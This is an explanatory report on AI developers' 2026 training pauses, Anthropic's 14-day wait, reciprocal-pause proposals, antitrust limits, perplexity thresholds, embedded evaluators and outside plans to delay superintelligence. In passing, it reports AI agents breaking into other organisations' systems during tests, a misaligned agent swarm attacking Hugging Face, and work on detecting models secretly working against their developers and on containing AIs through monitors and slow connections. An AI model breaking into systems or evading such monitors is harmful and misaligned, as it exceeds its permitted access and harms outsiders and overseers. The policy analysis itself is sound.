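On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued for slowing down. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January" to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment. He wrote that no incident or credible suspicion of one had caused the delay, in a passage quoted in full in *Amodei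 Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). According to WPXI, Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

Anthropic had disclosed the delay to investors five weeks earlier, in the prospectus it filed on 26 October for its stock market listing, where Tech Trenches found it. The company wrote that it had put off the start of pretraining for its new base model "for more than a month" to make its weights harder to steal. It included the delay among the risks to its business and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce revenue.

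The prospectus is valuable evidence because a false statement in it could expose Anthropic to legal action. For this reason, even Tech Trenches, which suspects the company of using safety warnings to promote itself, accepts that Anthropic moved something. The date shows that Anthropic decided before METR published its findings on 5 November and before Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met its automated research threshold. The delay can't have been a response to either announcement, though the company may already have known much of what was in them.

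#### What six weeks cost

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a developer makes no progress while its rival continues at its usual speed, the developer loses a week of its lead for every week of delay. A six-week delay would therefore cut a three-month lead (about 13 weeks) by 46%, to seven weeks, and a six-month lead (about 26 weeks) by 23%, to 20 weeks.

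| Length of a complete stop | Share of a three-month lead lost | Share of a six-month lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 12% | 6% |
| Two weeks | 15% | 8% |
| Six weeks | 46% | 23% |
| Thirteen weeks | 100% | 50% |

The longest delay that fits Amodei's "November to January" is thirteen weeks, from November 1 to January 31. Anthropic hasn't published the exact dates.

All these figures overstate how much of its lead a company loses if its other work continues. If half of its gains would have come from RL training and other research that it doesn't delay, stopping the rest for six weeks shortens its lead by about three weeks, which is 23% of a three-month lead or 12% of a six-month one. Anthropic can also use the idle chips for other work. But METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks of lost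 progress in late 2026 would equal about twelve weeks at the earlier pace.

The pause could even have left Anthropic's schedule almost unchanged. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asks whether the company might have finished one round of pretraining and planned to spend the following weeks on later training anyway. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replies that someone inside would probably expose such a pretence. That is plausible if the company lied outright about its schedule, but a company's plans change often, and employees might honestly disagree about when a run would otherwise have begun.

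RogerDearnaley, also commenting there, thinks the delay is only part of what Anthropic sacrificed. He reads Amodei's essay as saying that the company has moved a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety. This could slow Anthropic for longer than the six weeks, depending on how many people moved and for how long. He also notes that OpenAI lost a similar amount of time to its own safety problems in the autumn. Anthropic may therefore have stopped alone at a time when doing so put it at less of a competitive disadvantage than usual.

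Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI. The rise is weak evidence of what investors thought the delay would cost. The delay had already been in the prospectus for five weeks, and index funds had to buy the shares at that day's close because MSCI was adding them to its global indexes.

### The 14-day wait

Anthropic also announced an experimental rule for future models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the company will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to improve the capabilities of later ones. It may use the model immediately for work on alignment, security and safety. Amodei described the wait as a small first step towards a speed limit that would prevent full recursive self-improvement. He also wants a law requiring a longer wait.

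Anthropic's 14-day wait restricts only the newest model. Researchers can still use the previous one to write code and run experiments, so the wait's effect on their work depends on how much better the new model is at these tasks. If the improvement is small, they lose little. Unless Anthropic drops the rule, it would slow research far more during rapid recursive self-improvement, because each model would be much more useful than the last. The rule would also be more important during that period.

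The effect also depends on how often the company trains such models. Anthropic's releases of 22 September and 9 November were 48 days apart. If every interval were that long and every new model advanced the frontier, the newest model would be unavailable for capability research at most 29% of the time (14 ÷ 48). The company may also spend some of the 14 days on safety tests that it would have done before wider internal use anyway.

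The line between safety and capability research is hard to draw. Suppose the new model finds a way to make training runs fail less often. Engineers could use this to make the next model more reliable, which is a safety gain, and also to train it faster. Anthropic decides how to classify such work. Tech Trenches objects that Amodei says in his essay that an evaluator could judge the difference, but doesn't say that anyone will check the wait or publish a record of how staff used the model. An embedded evaluator with access to those records could do the checking, and Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, so this weakness should be easy to remedy.

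### What Google, Meta and xAI did meanwhile

The other large developers mostly continued releasing models. Meta released Muse Glimmer on 10 August and xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, shortly before OpenAI announced its pause. PYMNTS contrasted Meta with OpenAI in an article titled *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September. On 30 September, the day before OpenAI resumed training, Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, but restricted access at first.

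According to KTVU, Meta's Muse broke into another company after an outside testing firm accidentally left it with internet access, and Google's Gemini committed three break-ins during tests in May. Google disclosed its break-ins in September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal. Neither company is known to have paused training in response. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, did say in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, but he saw no need for the whole industry to slow down.

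At least some rivals therefore kept going while OpenAI and Anthropic stopped, which is a premise of the argument against lone pauses. The stops were too short to show whether a careful company would fall behind the leading developers. OpenAI wrote in November that its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", which it did not estimate, and complained that it had to make such decisions without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards.

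### Which stops followed a published clause

Only the slowdown of Astra clearly applied a pause clause that was in force at the time.

| Case | What stopped | Length | Condition for restarting | Published pause clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, RL pause | RL training of the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Stronger environments and wider monitoring | Evidence about a threshold contributed, but no clause required this pause |
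| OpenAI, largest RL run | One planned run | Until 28 August; planned start unknown | More evidence of alignment and working safeguards | None |
| OpenAI, Astra | Jobs below the new security standard, and release | From 7 August; release in September | Safeguards in place | Preparedness Framework |
| OpenAI, September pause | RL training, testing and tool use by the most capable models | 11 days | Gap closed and further attack tests done | None yet published |
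| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Public release | Open-ended | Not specified | None cited |
| Anthropic, Mythos | General release | February to June | Not specified | Presented as a choice |
| Anthropic, next base model | Start of pretraining | At least six weeks | Anthropic satisfied with security and alignment | Presented as a choice |
| Anthropic, 14-day wait | Use of a new frontier model in capability research | 14 days for each model | None beyond the wait | New voluntary rule |

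OpenAI's September pause roughly matched what its safety guidelines for RL training recommend when a flaw undermines a safety case, but the company published those guidelines eight days after the incident.

Published clauses therefore explain little of what the companies did. This can be reassuring, since both companies stopped in situations that their policies had not covered. But outsiders could not have predicted the stops from those policies, and could not have cited a broken promise if the companies had carried on.

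### How much the companies gave up

One reading of these events is that companies do stop alone, to their own disadvantage, while their rivals continue. The strongest evidence is that Anthropic held Mythos back for months, and delayed pretraining when no accident had forced it to. OpenAI also paused more than it had to in September, when it stopped all its most capable models after an incident in a single run. Developers who cared only about winning, as in the harshest version of a prisoner's dilemma, would have done none of this.

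A sceptic could say that companies stop briefly, after something has gone wrong, and on dates that only they can confirm. This fits OpenAI's training pauses well. A company whose agents have just attacked outsiders also has ordinary reasons to stop, such as avoiding lawsuits and further damage, so we can infer little from these pauses about what it would do if the danger fell mainly on others. Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic's warnings have often coincided with product launches or fundraising, but admits that it can't prove anyone planned this.

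The sceptics are right about training, except in the case of Anthropic's pretraining delay, which followed no known incident and which the company had to disclose to investors under threat of legal liability. They are also right that no outsider has confirmed when any of these training pauses began or ended. Withheld releases are easier to check, because customers would notice if the company sold the model, but how much the company gives up by withholding it depends on a planned release date that only the company knows.

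Even on the more generous reading, the companies gave up little by stopping compared with what a strong pause clause could require. An 11-day stop uses up at most 12% of a three-month lead, whereas Anthropic's old promise could have required a stop of nine months or more, at least three times that lead. The 2026 pauses make it reasonable to expect OpenAI and Anthropic to stop for a few weeks to repair a known flaw, but give little reason to expect either to stop for most of a year while a rival overtook it.

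## Proposals for companies to slow down together

A developer that would refuse to pause for most of a year while a rival overtook it might agree if the rival paused too. In a reciprocal pause, a developer offers to stop on condition that other named developers also stop, so it doesn't risk being overtaken because it stopped alone. Such an offer could end the race in an assurance game, where each developer prefers to stop if the others do.

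For a joint pause to work, companies must agree on what counts as stopping, and each must be able to check that the others have stopped. A company's offer to stop if its rivals do is also less likely to succeed the more rivals it names. If four others must join and each has an independent 80% chance of joining, the chance that all four join is about 41% (0.8⁴). If every company waits for the others to go first, none will stop. Most of the companies' own recent proposals would slow development until safety work can keep up, rather than pause it.

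### Coordinated pausing after a failed test

Alaga and Schuett proposed in September 2023 that when one company's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, all the companies should stop related work. That company would notify the others, and together they would study the capability and put precautions in place before anyone resumed.

Because every company stops when one gets a bad test result, none can profit from a rival's failure by carrying on. But the incentives to test honestly are mixed, because the leader has the most to lose from a failed test, while a company far behind might welcome one that holds up the leaders.

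Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to run the scheme. Companies could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement with each other, let one auditor test all their models, or be legally required to test and pause. Only the legal requirement would bind a company that refused to join. A shared auditor would partly solve the problem of checking, since no company would have to trust a rival's account of its own tests.

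### Appeals to governments in the summer of 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic published a statement on recursive self-improvement that called for keeping open the option to slow down. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes its main condition, that several well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to agree. CFR calls this an extremely complex form of arms control and doubts that the race can slow down. The condition is demanding because one well-funded company in any country could prevent a slowdown by refusing.

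Anthropic said it would spend the following months bringing governments together, according to Scientific American. The magazine quotes a sceptic who thought that, even leaving China aside, "Elon Musk would never slow down". It also notes that the statement came days after Anthropic confidentially filed for its stock market listing. That timing is a reason to doubt the company's motives, but not its claims about what a slowdown requires.

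Amodei made a related case the same month. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who takes a whole day to say hello. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory tests for four risks: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research.

In July, employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked governments to pace AI development. Fist, Khan and colleagues assessed the letter's claims in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They found, with reservations, empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research. They also offered policies meant to be worthwhile whether or not governments decide to slow AI down.

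### Amodei's three steps

In September, Amodei (2026) took up the employees' phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

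Amodei had thought the 2023 calls to slow down made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He thinks current models are good enough subjects that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. His argument for pacing therefore depends largely on safety researchers using the time well, unlike proposals that value delay for its own sake.

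His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives an outside team continuing, employee-like access. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents, and helps to assess training as well as finished models.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
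3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and without conditions. The other steps depend on rivals or governments, and Anthropic made no promise to slow down in the meantime. Its prospectus says the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", as quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Investors therefore had no grounds to treat the essay as a schedule, though the company did delay its next pretraining run.

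### Five principles for a law

By 30 November Amodei wanted legislation. He wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", in a passage quoted by thezvi. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises the five principles, which would apply only to frontier companies:

- **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release. They would also report serious incidents.
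- **Testing and audits.** Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to accept them.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before the company could use it to advance later frontier models. Safety work would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.
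- **Pacing by capability.** Regulators would block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and he suggests no figures.

The waiting period is the most concrete of these proposals. Anthropic's September and November releases were 48 days apart. If it finished a much more capable model at that interval, a 60-day wait would keep its researchers from ever using the newest model to improve capabilities, because the next one would arrive 12 days before the wait ended. The rule would also slow fully automated AI development. If a company has to wait before using each generation to help build the next, it can complete at most six generations a year with a 60-day wait, or four with a 90-day wait, even if training takes no time.

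The speed limit restricts how often a company can move to a new generation of models, but not how much more capable each generation can be. Four very large jumps in a year would comply with it. To prevent them, regulators would have to judge the risk unacceptable under the second principle or apply the fifth principle's capability thresholds, which nobody has yet set. A company might also avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none of which produced a "much more capable" model, so the agency would have to measure cumulative gains across several models.

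Anthropic has begun to follow some of the principles, including a 14-day version of the wait. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company has moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from its RL, pretraining and inference teams, to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others. It has also begun requiring tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Diario TI notes that Amodei presents these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

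thezvi supports most of the principles but doubts that they have "teeth". He thinks a company such as Meta or xAI could write a risk report that satisfied the law and revealed little, and points out that Anthropic itself wrote one framework for California's law and another for its own use. The objection is strongest against the first principle. It is weaker against the second and fifth, because a regulator that can block a training run doesn't have to accept a company's report.

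thezvi also asks Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included everyone. Amodei has three objections to pausing: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. A pause that China verifiably joined would answer only the first. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he names no evidence that would change his mind. His November essay therefore does not offer a reciprocal pause, even though he justifies his opposition to pausing partly by what rivals would do.

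Others want much stronger limits. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that AI safety experts criticized the principles because they would not stop the most dangerous advances. It adds that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers commit to not crossing common limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he proposes basing the limits on perplexity and other measurements.

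A language model reads text one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. Suppose the model gave the next four tokens in a file probabilities of 50%, 25%, 80% and 40%, which multiply to 0.04. Its log-perplexity is minus the average natural logarithm of these probabilities, or −ln(0.04) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.80. Its perplexity is *e* to that power, about 2.2, meaning that it was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens. A slightly better model that gave the same tokens 60%, 30%, 80% and 45% would have a log-perplexity of 0.68.

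OpenAI measures this on its own internal code, which it keeps out of the training data. The table gives log-perplexities published by OpenAI and Microsoft. The last column uses each score to calculate the average probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model assigned to the token that actually came next.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability of the actual token |
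|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.27 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

Models with very different abilities therefore score only a few percentage points apart. If developers set the first limit at 0.70, OpenAI's mathematical model would be 0.06 below it, somewhat less than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Pachocki says that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. This is an argument for a limit that doesn't depend on predicting abilities, but it also means that any particular number is partly a guess.

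#### What the score leaves out

Pachocki concedes four weaknesses. One is that scores are hard to compare across developers, who use different test data, train on different mixtures of text and divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one company's model has a log-perplexity of 0.80 with tokens that average four bytes, and another's has 0.90 with tokens that average five. The first has the better score per token, but the second predicts the text better, because it scores 0.18 per byte and the first scores 0.20. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, has suggested scoring per byte for this reason. Microsoft could report a comparable score for MAI-2 Base only because it used OpenAI's test data and divided the text into tokens the same way.

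Perplexity also doesn't reflect gains made after pretraining, which is a serious problem for a limit on capability. A model can do far more when it reasons at length before answering, but its perplexity doesn't improve. According to thezvi, OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A perplexity limit just below GPT-4's score would have stopped almost none of the progress OpenAI made in that time. If companies accepted such a limit now, they would have a strong reason to put more effort into RL and reasoning.

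Pachocki also concedes that perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and that nobody knows the lowest score a model could achieve. As models approach that minimum, smaller improvements in the score will correspond to larger gains in intelligence. Regulators would then need finer measurements just when mistakes became more dangerous. A company could also make its model look safer than it was by choosing test data on which the model did badly, so someone else would have to choose the data and keep it secret.

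Even so, perplexity has an advantage over limits on computing power. Companies keep finding ways to get more capability from the same number of chips, and perplexity would reflect such gains in pretraining, while a limit on chips would not. Two METR employees quoted by thezvi, one speaking for himself, welcomed OpenAI's decision to publish its scores. Combining perplexity with other tests, as OpenAI suggests, makes more sense than using perplexity alone.

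#### Limits relative to people

In a post of 30 November, OpenAI proposed "evolving limits" on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, which could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. It argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. Perplexity is poorly suited to setting these limits because no score corresponds to human-level intelligence. It could show that one model is better than another, but not how far either exceeds the people who supervise it.

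OpenAI wants the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, or how well people and tools can see what a model is doing. Pachocki's example is a successor to the monitors that now read a model's written reasoning. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), relaying Reuters, notes that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* adds that Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date.

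In the meantime, OpenAI is contributing by publishing its scores, which gives competitors a clearer idea of its progress. It has not promised to stop unilaterally at any score. Anthropic has not published comparable figures, and thezvi suspects that securities law makes this difficult until 14 December, when the quiet period after its listing ends. He also complains that Anthropic prefers tests of capability but has not named a concrete alternative to perplexity.

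Someone would have to maintain any common measure. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body for the industry. Such a body could hold the secret test data and calculate every company's score. It would need enough access to confirm that each company had submitted its most capable model.

### Which agreements antitrust law might forbid

A reciprocal pause raises an antitrust problem that a unilateral one avoids. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against collusion, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually treat agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output as illegal, whatever their justification. For many other agreements, they weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. If Anthropic tells OpenAI "we will stop training if you do" and OpenAI accepts, a court could treat this as an agreement between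 competitors to limit output.

Companies that agree to slow down for safety reasons may still violate antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because companies can't justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI developers could argue that an untested model is not merely a cheaper product but a danger to people who never chose to use it, but nobody knows whether a court would accept this.

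The risk depends on what the companies do together:

| Arrangement | Likely legal risk in the United States |
|---|---|
| Each company decides alone to slow down | Low, even if others follow, provided there is no agreement |
| Companies jointly ask for a law | Low, because the law largely protects joint petitions to government |
| Companies develop common safety tests or share safety research | Usually lower, unless they use the tests to exclude rivals |
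| Companies exchange training plans and release dates | Higher, because the information could help them to coordinate commercially |
| Companies agree not to train or release models above a limit | Highest, because this resembles an agreement to restrict output |

Antitrust law therefore favours the kind of pause that companies have the least reason to keep. A shared evaluator could reduce the antitrust risk of exchanging information, since rivals would not see each other's plans, but an agreement to stop would still be an agreement between competitors.

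Amodei wrote in September that some of the most useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would require government support. Congress could exempt certain safety agreements from antitrust law. Regulators could also say they did not intend to challenge an agreement, but private parties could still sue and, if they won, recover three times their losses. The simplest solution would be a law that imposed the same limit on every company, because the companies would then not need an agreement with each other. Amodei's move from coordination in September to legislation in November fits this reasoning.

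In a post quoted by thezvi, Altman argues that some work can start now, because companies agreed under a White House accord to develop safety standards and best practices, and talks about perplexity could help them do so. Talks about how to measure progress should carry much less legal risk than an agreement to stop at a particular score, so his approach could lead companies to agree on a measure but perhaps not on a limit.

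### What access evaluators have received

Companies that agree to reciprocal limits need trustworthy evidence that their rivals are obeying them. In September, Amodei and Altman both promised to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. So far, Anthropic has come much closer than OpenAI to providing it.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, this access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work for rival companies. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company tries to share such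 details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. The six work separately from METR colleagues who have other projects with Anthropic.

METR can publish its conclusions about risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's permission. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, and that METR may say publicly whether it thinks those redactions were justified. These terms give METR more freedom than the companies first wanted. According to CNA, Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over publication.

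METR published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. But thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions in its study of accelerating research, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks. Bottlenecks affect whether progress will keep speeding up, so outsiders lack evidence they need to judge how urgent it is to pace AI development.

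METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has a narrower task and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic has also named the consultancy Accenture as an embedded evaluator and will pay for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. Anthropic itself requires evaluators to be financially independent, which Accenture doesn't obviously satisfy.

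OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the terms.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
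| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run | One run; a wider study of monitoring awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

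Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly retreat from.

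OpenAI linked the programme to the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. thezvi observes that it didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. The four projects may well find important problems, and no law forced OpenAI to allow them. But none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, the main task Amodei had in mind for embedded evaluators. METR's team inside Anthropic would probably notice if Anthropic broke a promise to stop training, but assessors who study one run or one set of tests at OpenAI could easily miss a second run.

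### How governments responded

The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support for Amodei's September plan, but President Trump refused to slow down. The blogger Alberto quotes him as saying "whoever wins AI wins". Altman replied that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize.

On 29 September Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Tom's Guide stresses that this oversight is voluntary and that the companies still control much of what outsiders see. The accord commits companies to being checked, which could help later agreements, but these terms don't require anyone to slow down. It may have lowered expectations, since OpenAI could present its limited programme as keeping a promise.

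Chinese state media treated Amodei's plan as an attempt to preserve American power. The Global Times, quoted by Alberto, said it aimed to hold back China's AI through technological barriers and exclude the country from global governance. There are some grounds for this criticism, because Amodei wants the United States to seek safety agreements with China while keeping its controls on chip exports. China would then be discussing limits with a country trying to preserve its lead.

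After Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in September, the two governments nevertheless agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue about advanced AI, with the next exchange due by November, according to Reuters. Amodei welcomed these steps. An incident channel could reduce the danger that one country mistakes an AI accident for an attack, but it does not limit training. Neither government has offered the other a reciprocal pause, and any such offer would need verification, perhaps through the chips.

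US legislation may become easier to pass. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report, notes that Amodei published his principles as Anthropic prepared for the Democrats to take control of Congress in January 2027. Trump could still veto a bill. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and some states are already acting. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general called 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

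### Whether pacing would protect the leading companies

Critics of pacing suspect that the leading companies want rules to protect themselves from competition. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) argues that large firms can more easily absorb compliance costs and influence common standards. It also notes that OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, when Amodei was its research director, over dangers that now look exaggerated.

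Amodei's main answer is that the law should apply only to frontier companies, so a small start-up would have no new duties. This protects most newcomers, but not the few that matter most to competition among the leading companies. A company catching up with Anthropic would have to start paying for audits and evaluators, and observing waiting periods, just as it became a serious rival. A rule that slows every company while preserving their order is attractive to the leader, and Amodei himself wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

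How much a rule favours the leader depends on its form. A waiting period slows all frontier companies alike, so a leader can keep its lead. A fixed limit on capability stops the leader first and lets the others catch up while it waits. OpenAI's perplexity limit is a fixed limit, and OpenAI would be among the first to reach it because it has reported the lowest scores so far. But a company could go beyond the limit by showing that it had sufficient safeguards, and the richest companies could probably do so soonest. Independent regulators could reduce this advantage by publishing the required tests and paying for smaller companies to take them.

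The accusation of self-interest is therefore partly right about the waiting period and much weaker against a fixed limit. It also doesn't show that the danger is invented. In 2026, agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems, and the companies had to disclose incidents that embarrassed them, although The Blaze can cite GPT-2 as a false alarm. A rule can make the public safer and protect the companies that asked for it, which is a good reason to have someone else set the thresholds.

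## What independent plans would stop, when and for how long

Most limits proposed by people outside the AI companies would stop more than any developer has offered to. The proposals differ mainly in timescale. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants at least 20 years without superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI, would delay superintelligence by about ten years and let development continue for much of that time. Advice written for a company acting alone assumes the company has a few months.

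### Plans that rule out certain systems

ControlAI published *A Narrow Path* in October 2024. In the plan's first phase, countries would pass laws and set up institutions intended to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for at least 20 years. In the second phase, international bodies would protect these measures against rivalry between states and rogue developers. Scientists would then work towards transformative AI under human control, by learning to measure intelligence and to engineer systems that are safe by design. The plan sets no date for building superintelligence.

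A ban on superintelligence alone would be hard to apply, because a developer could deny that its unfinished model would be superintelligent. ControlAI therefore adds bans on AIs that might lead to it: those that improve other AIs at machine speed, those that can break out of their environment, and those whose behaviour developers can't bound in advance. Licences would also limit how generally capable a system may be. In 2024, the ban on AIs that improve AIs would mostly have prevented developers from starting something new. Anthropic's models now speed up its research considerably, so the same ban would make the company stop some of what it already does.

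Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, defines AGI by its autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would rule out systems that combine all three at or above the level of the most capable people. Developers could still build what he calls Tool AI, which might be brilliant at one task, or broadly capable but under constant human supervision. A company could easily cross this line, because letting a supervised assistant act without approval makes it more autonomous.

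Aguirre's limits on computing power would make crossing it harder. He suggests a hard cap of 10²⁷ calculations for training a model, which limits how powerful it becomes, and another of 10²⁰ calculations per second for running it, which limits how fast it works. The second cap is roughly the peak output of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would take about 116 days at that rate to reach the training cap. A fixed cap permits more capable models each year as methods improve, so he also wants strict liability for the most dangerous systems and safety guarantees before anyone develops them. He would go further only once people have the scientific understanding and the institutions to do so safely, and he would leave that decision to humanity as a whole.

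MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would postpone superintelligence until adequate safeguards exist, which might take decades.

### Plan A's two stops

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a "Plan A" in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It is written as a story, but its authors are recommending the plan rather than predicting it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who helped write *AI 2040*, explains that America makes only good choices in the story, while other countries behave as the authors think they would.

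The schedule has four stages:

1. Around 2029 the two countries agree to a deal. They declare their computing power, and the whole world pauses new training runs while negotiations continue.
2. In the early 2030s training resumes under a ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same rate. Companies must publish how they train their models, though not the weights.
3. In the mid-2030s development stops again, when AI matches top human experts at almost all tasks.
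4. Around 2040, if people are very sure that the AIs are aligned, governments give them final say over dangers such as nuclear weapons. Humans continue to decide ordinary policy.

The last date is an estimate. The second stop may continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of a podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan. Astral Codex Ten adds that even after the handover, the AIs should take until 2100 to build superintelligence if they need that long to be sure.

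The second stop comes when AIs reach the level of top experts, because the authors think people could still contain such AIs without trusting them, but could not contain a superintelligence. The expert-level AIs would work in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would watch them and report anything suspicious to people.

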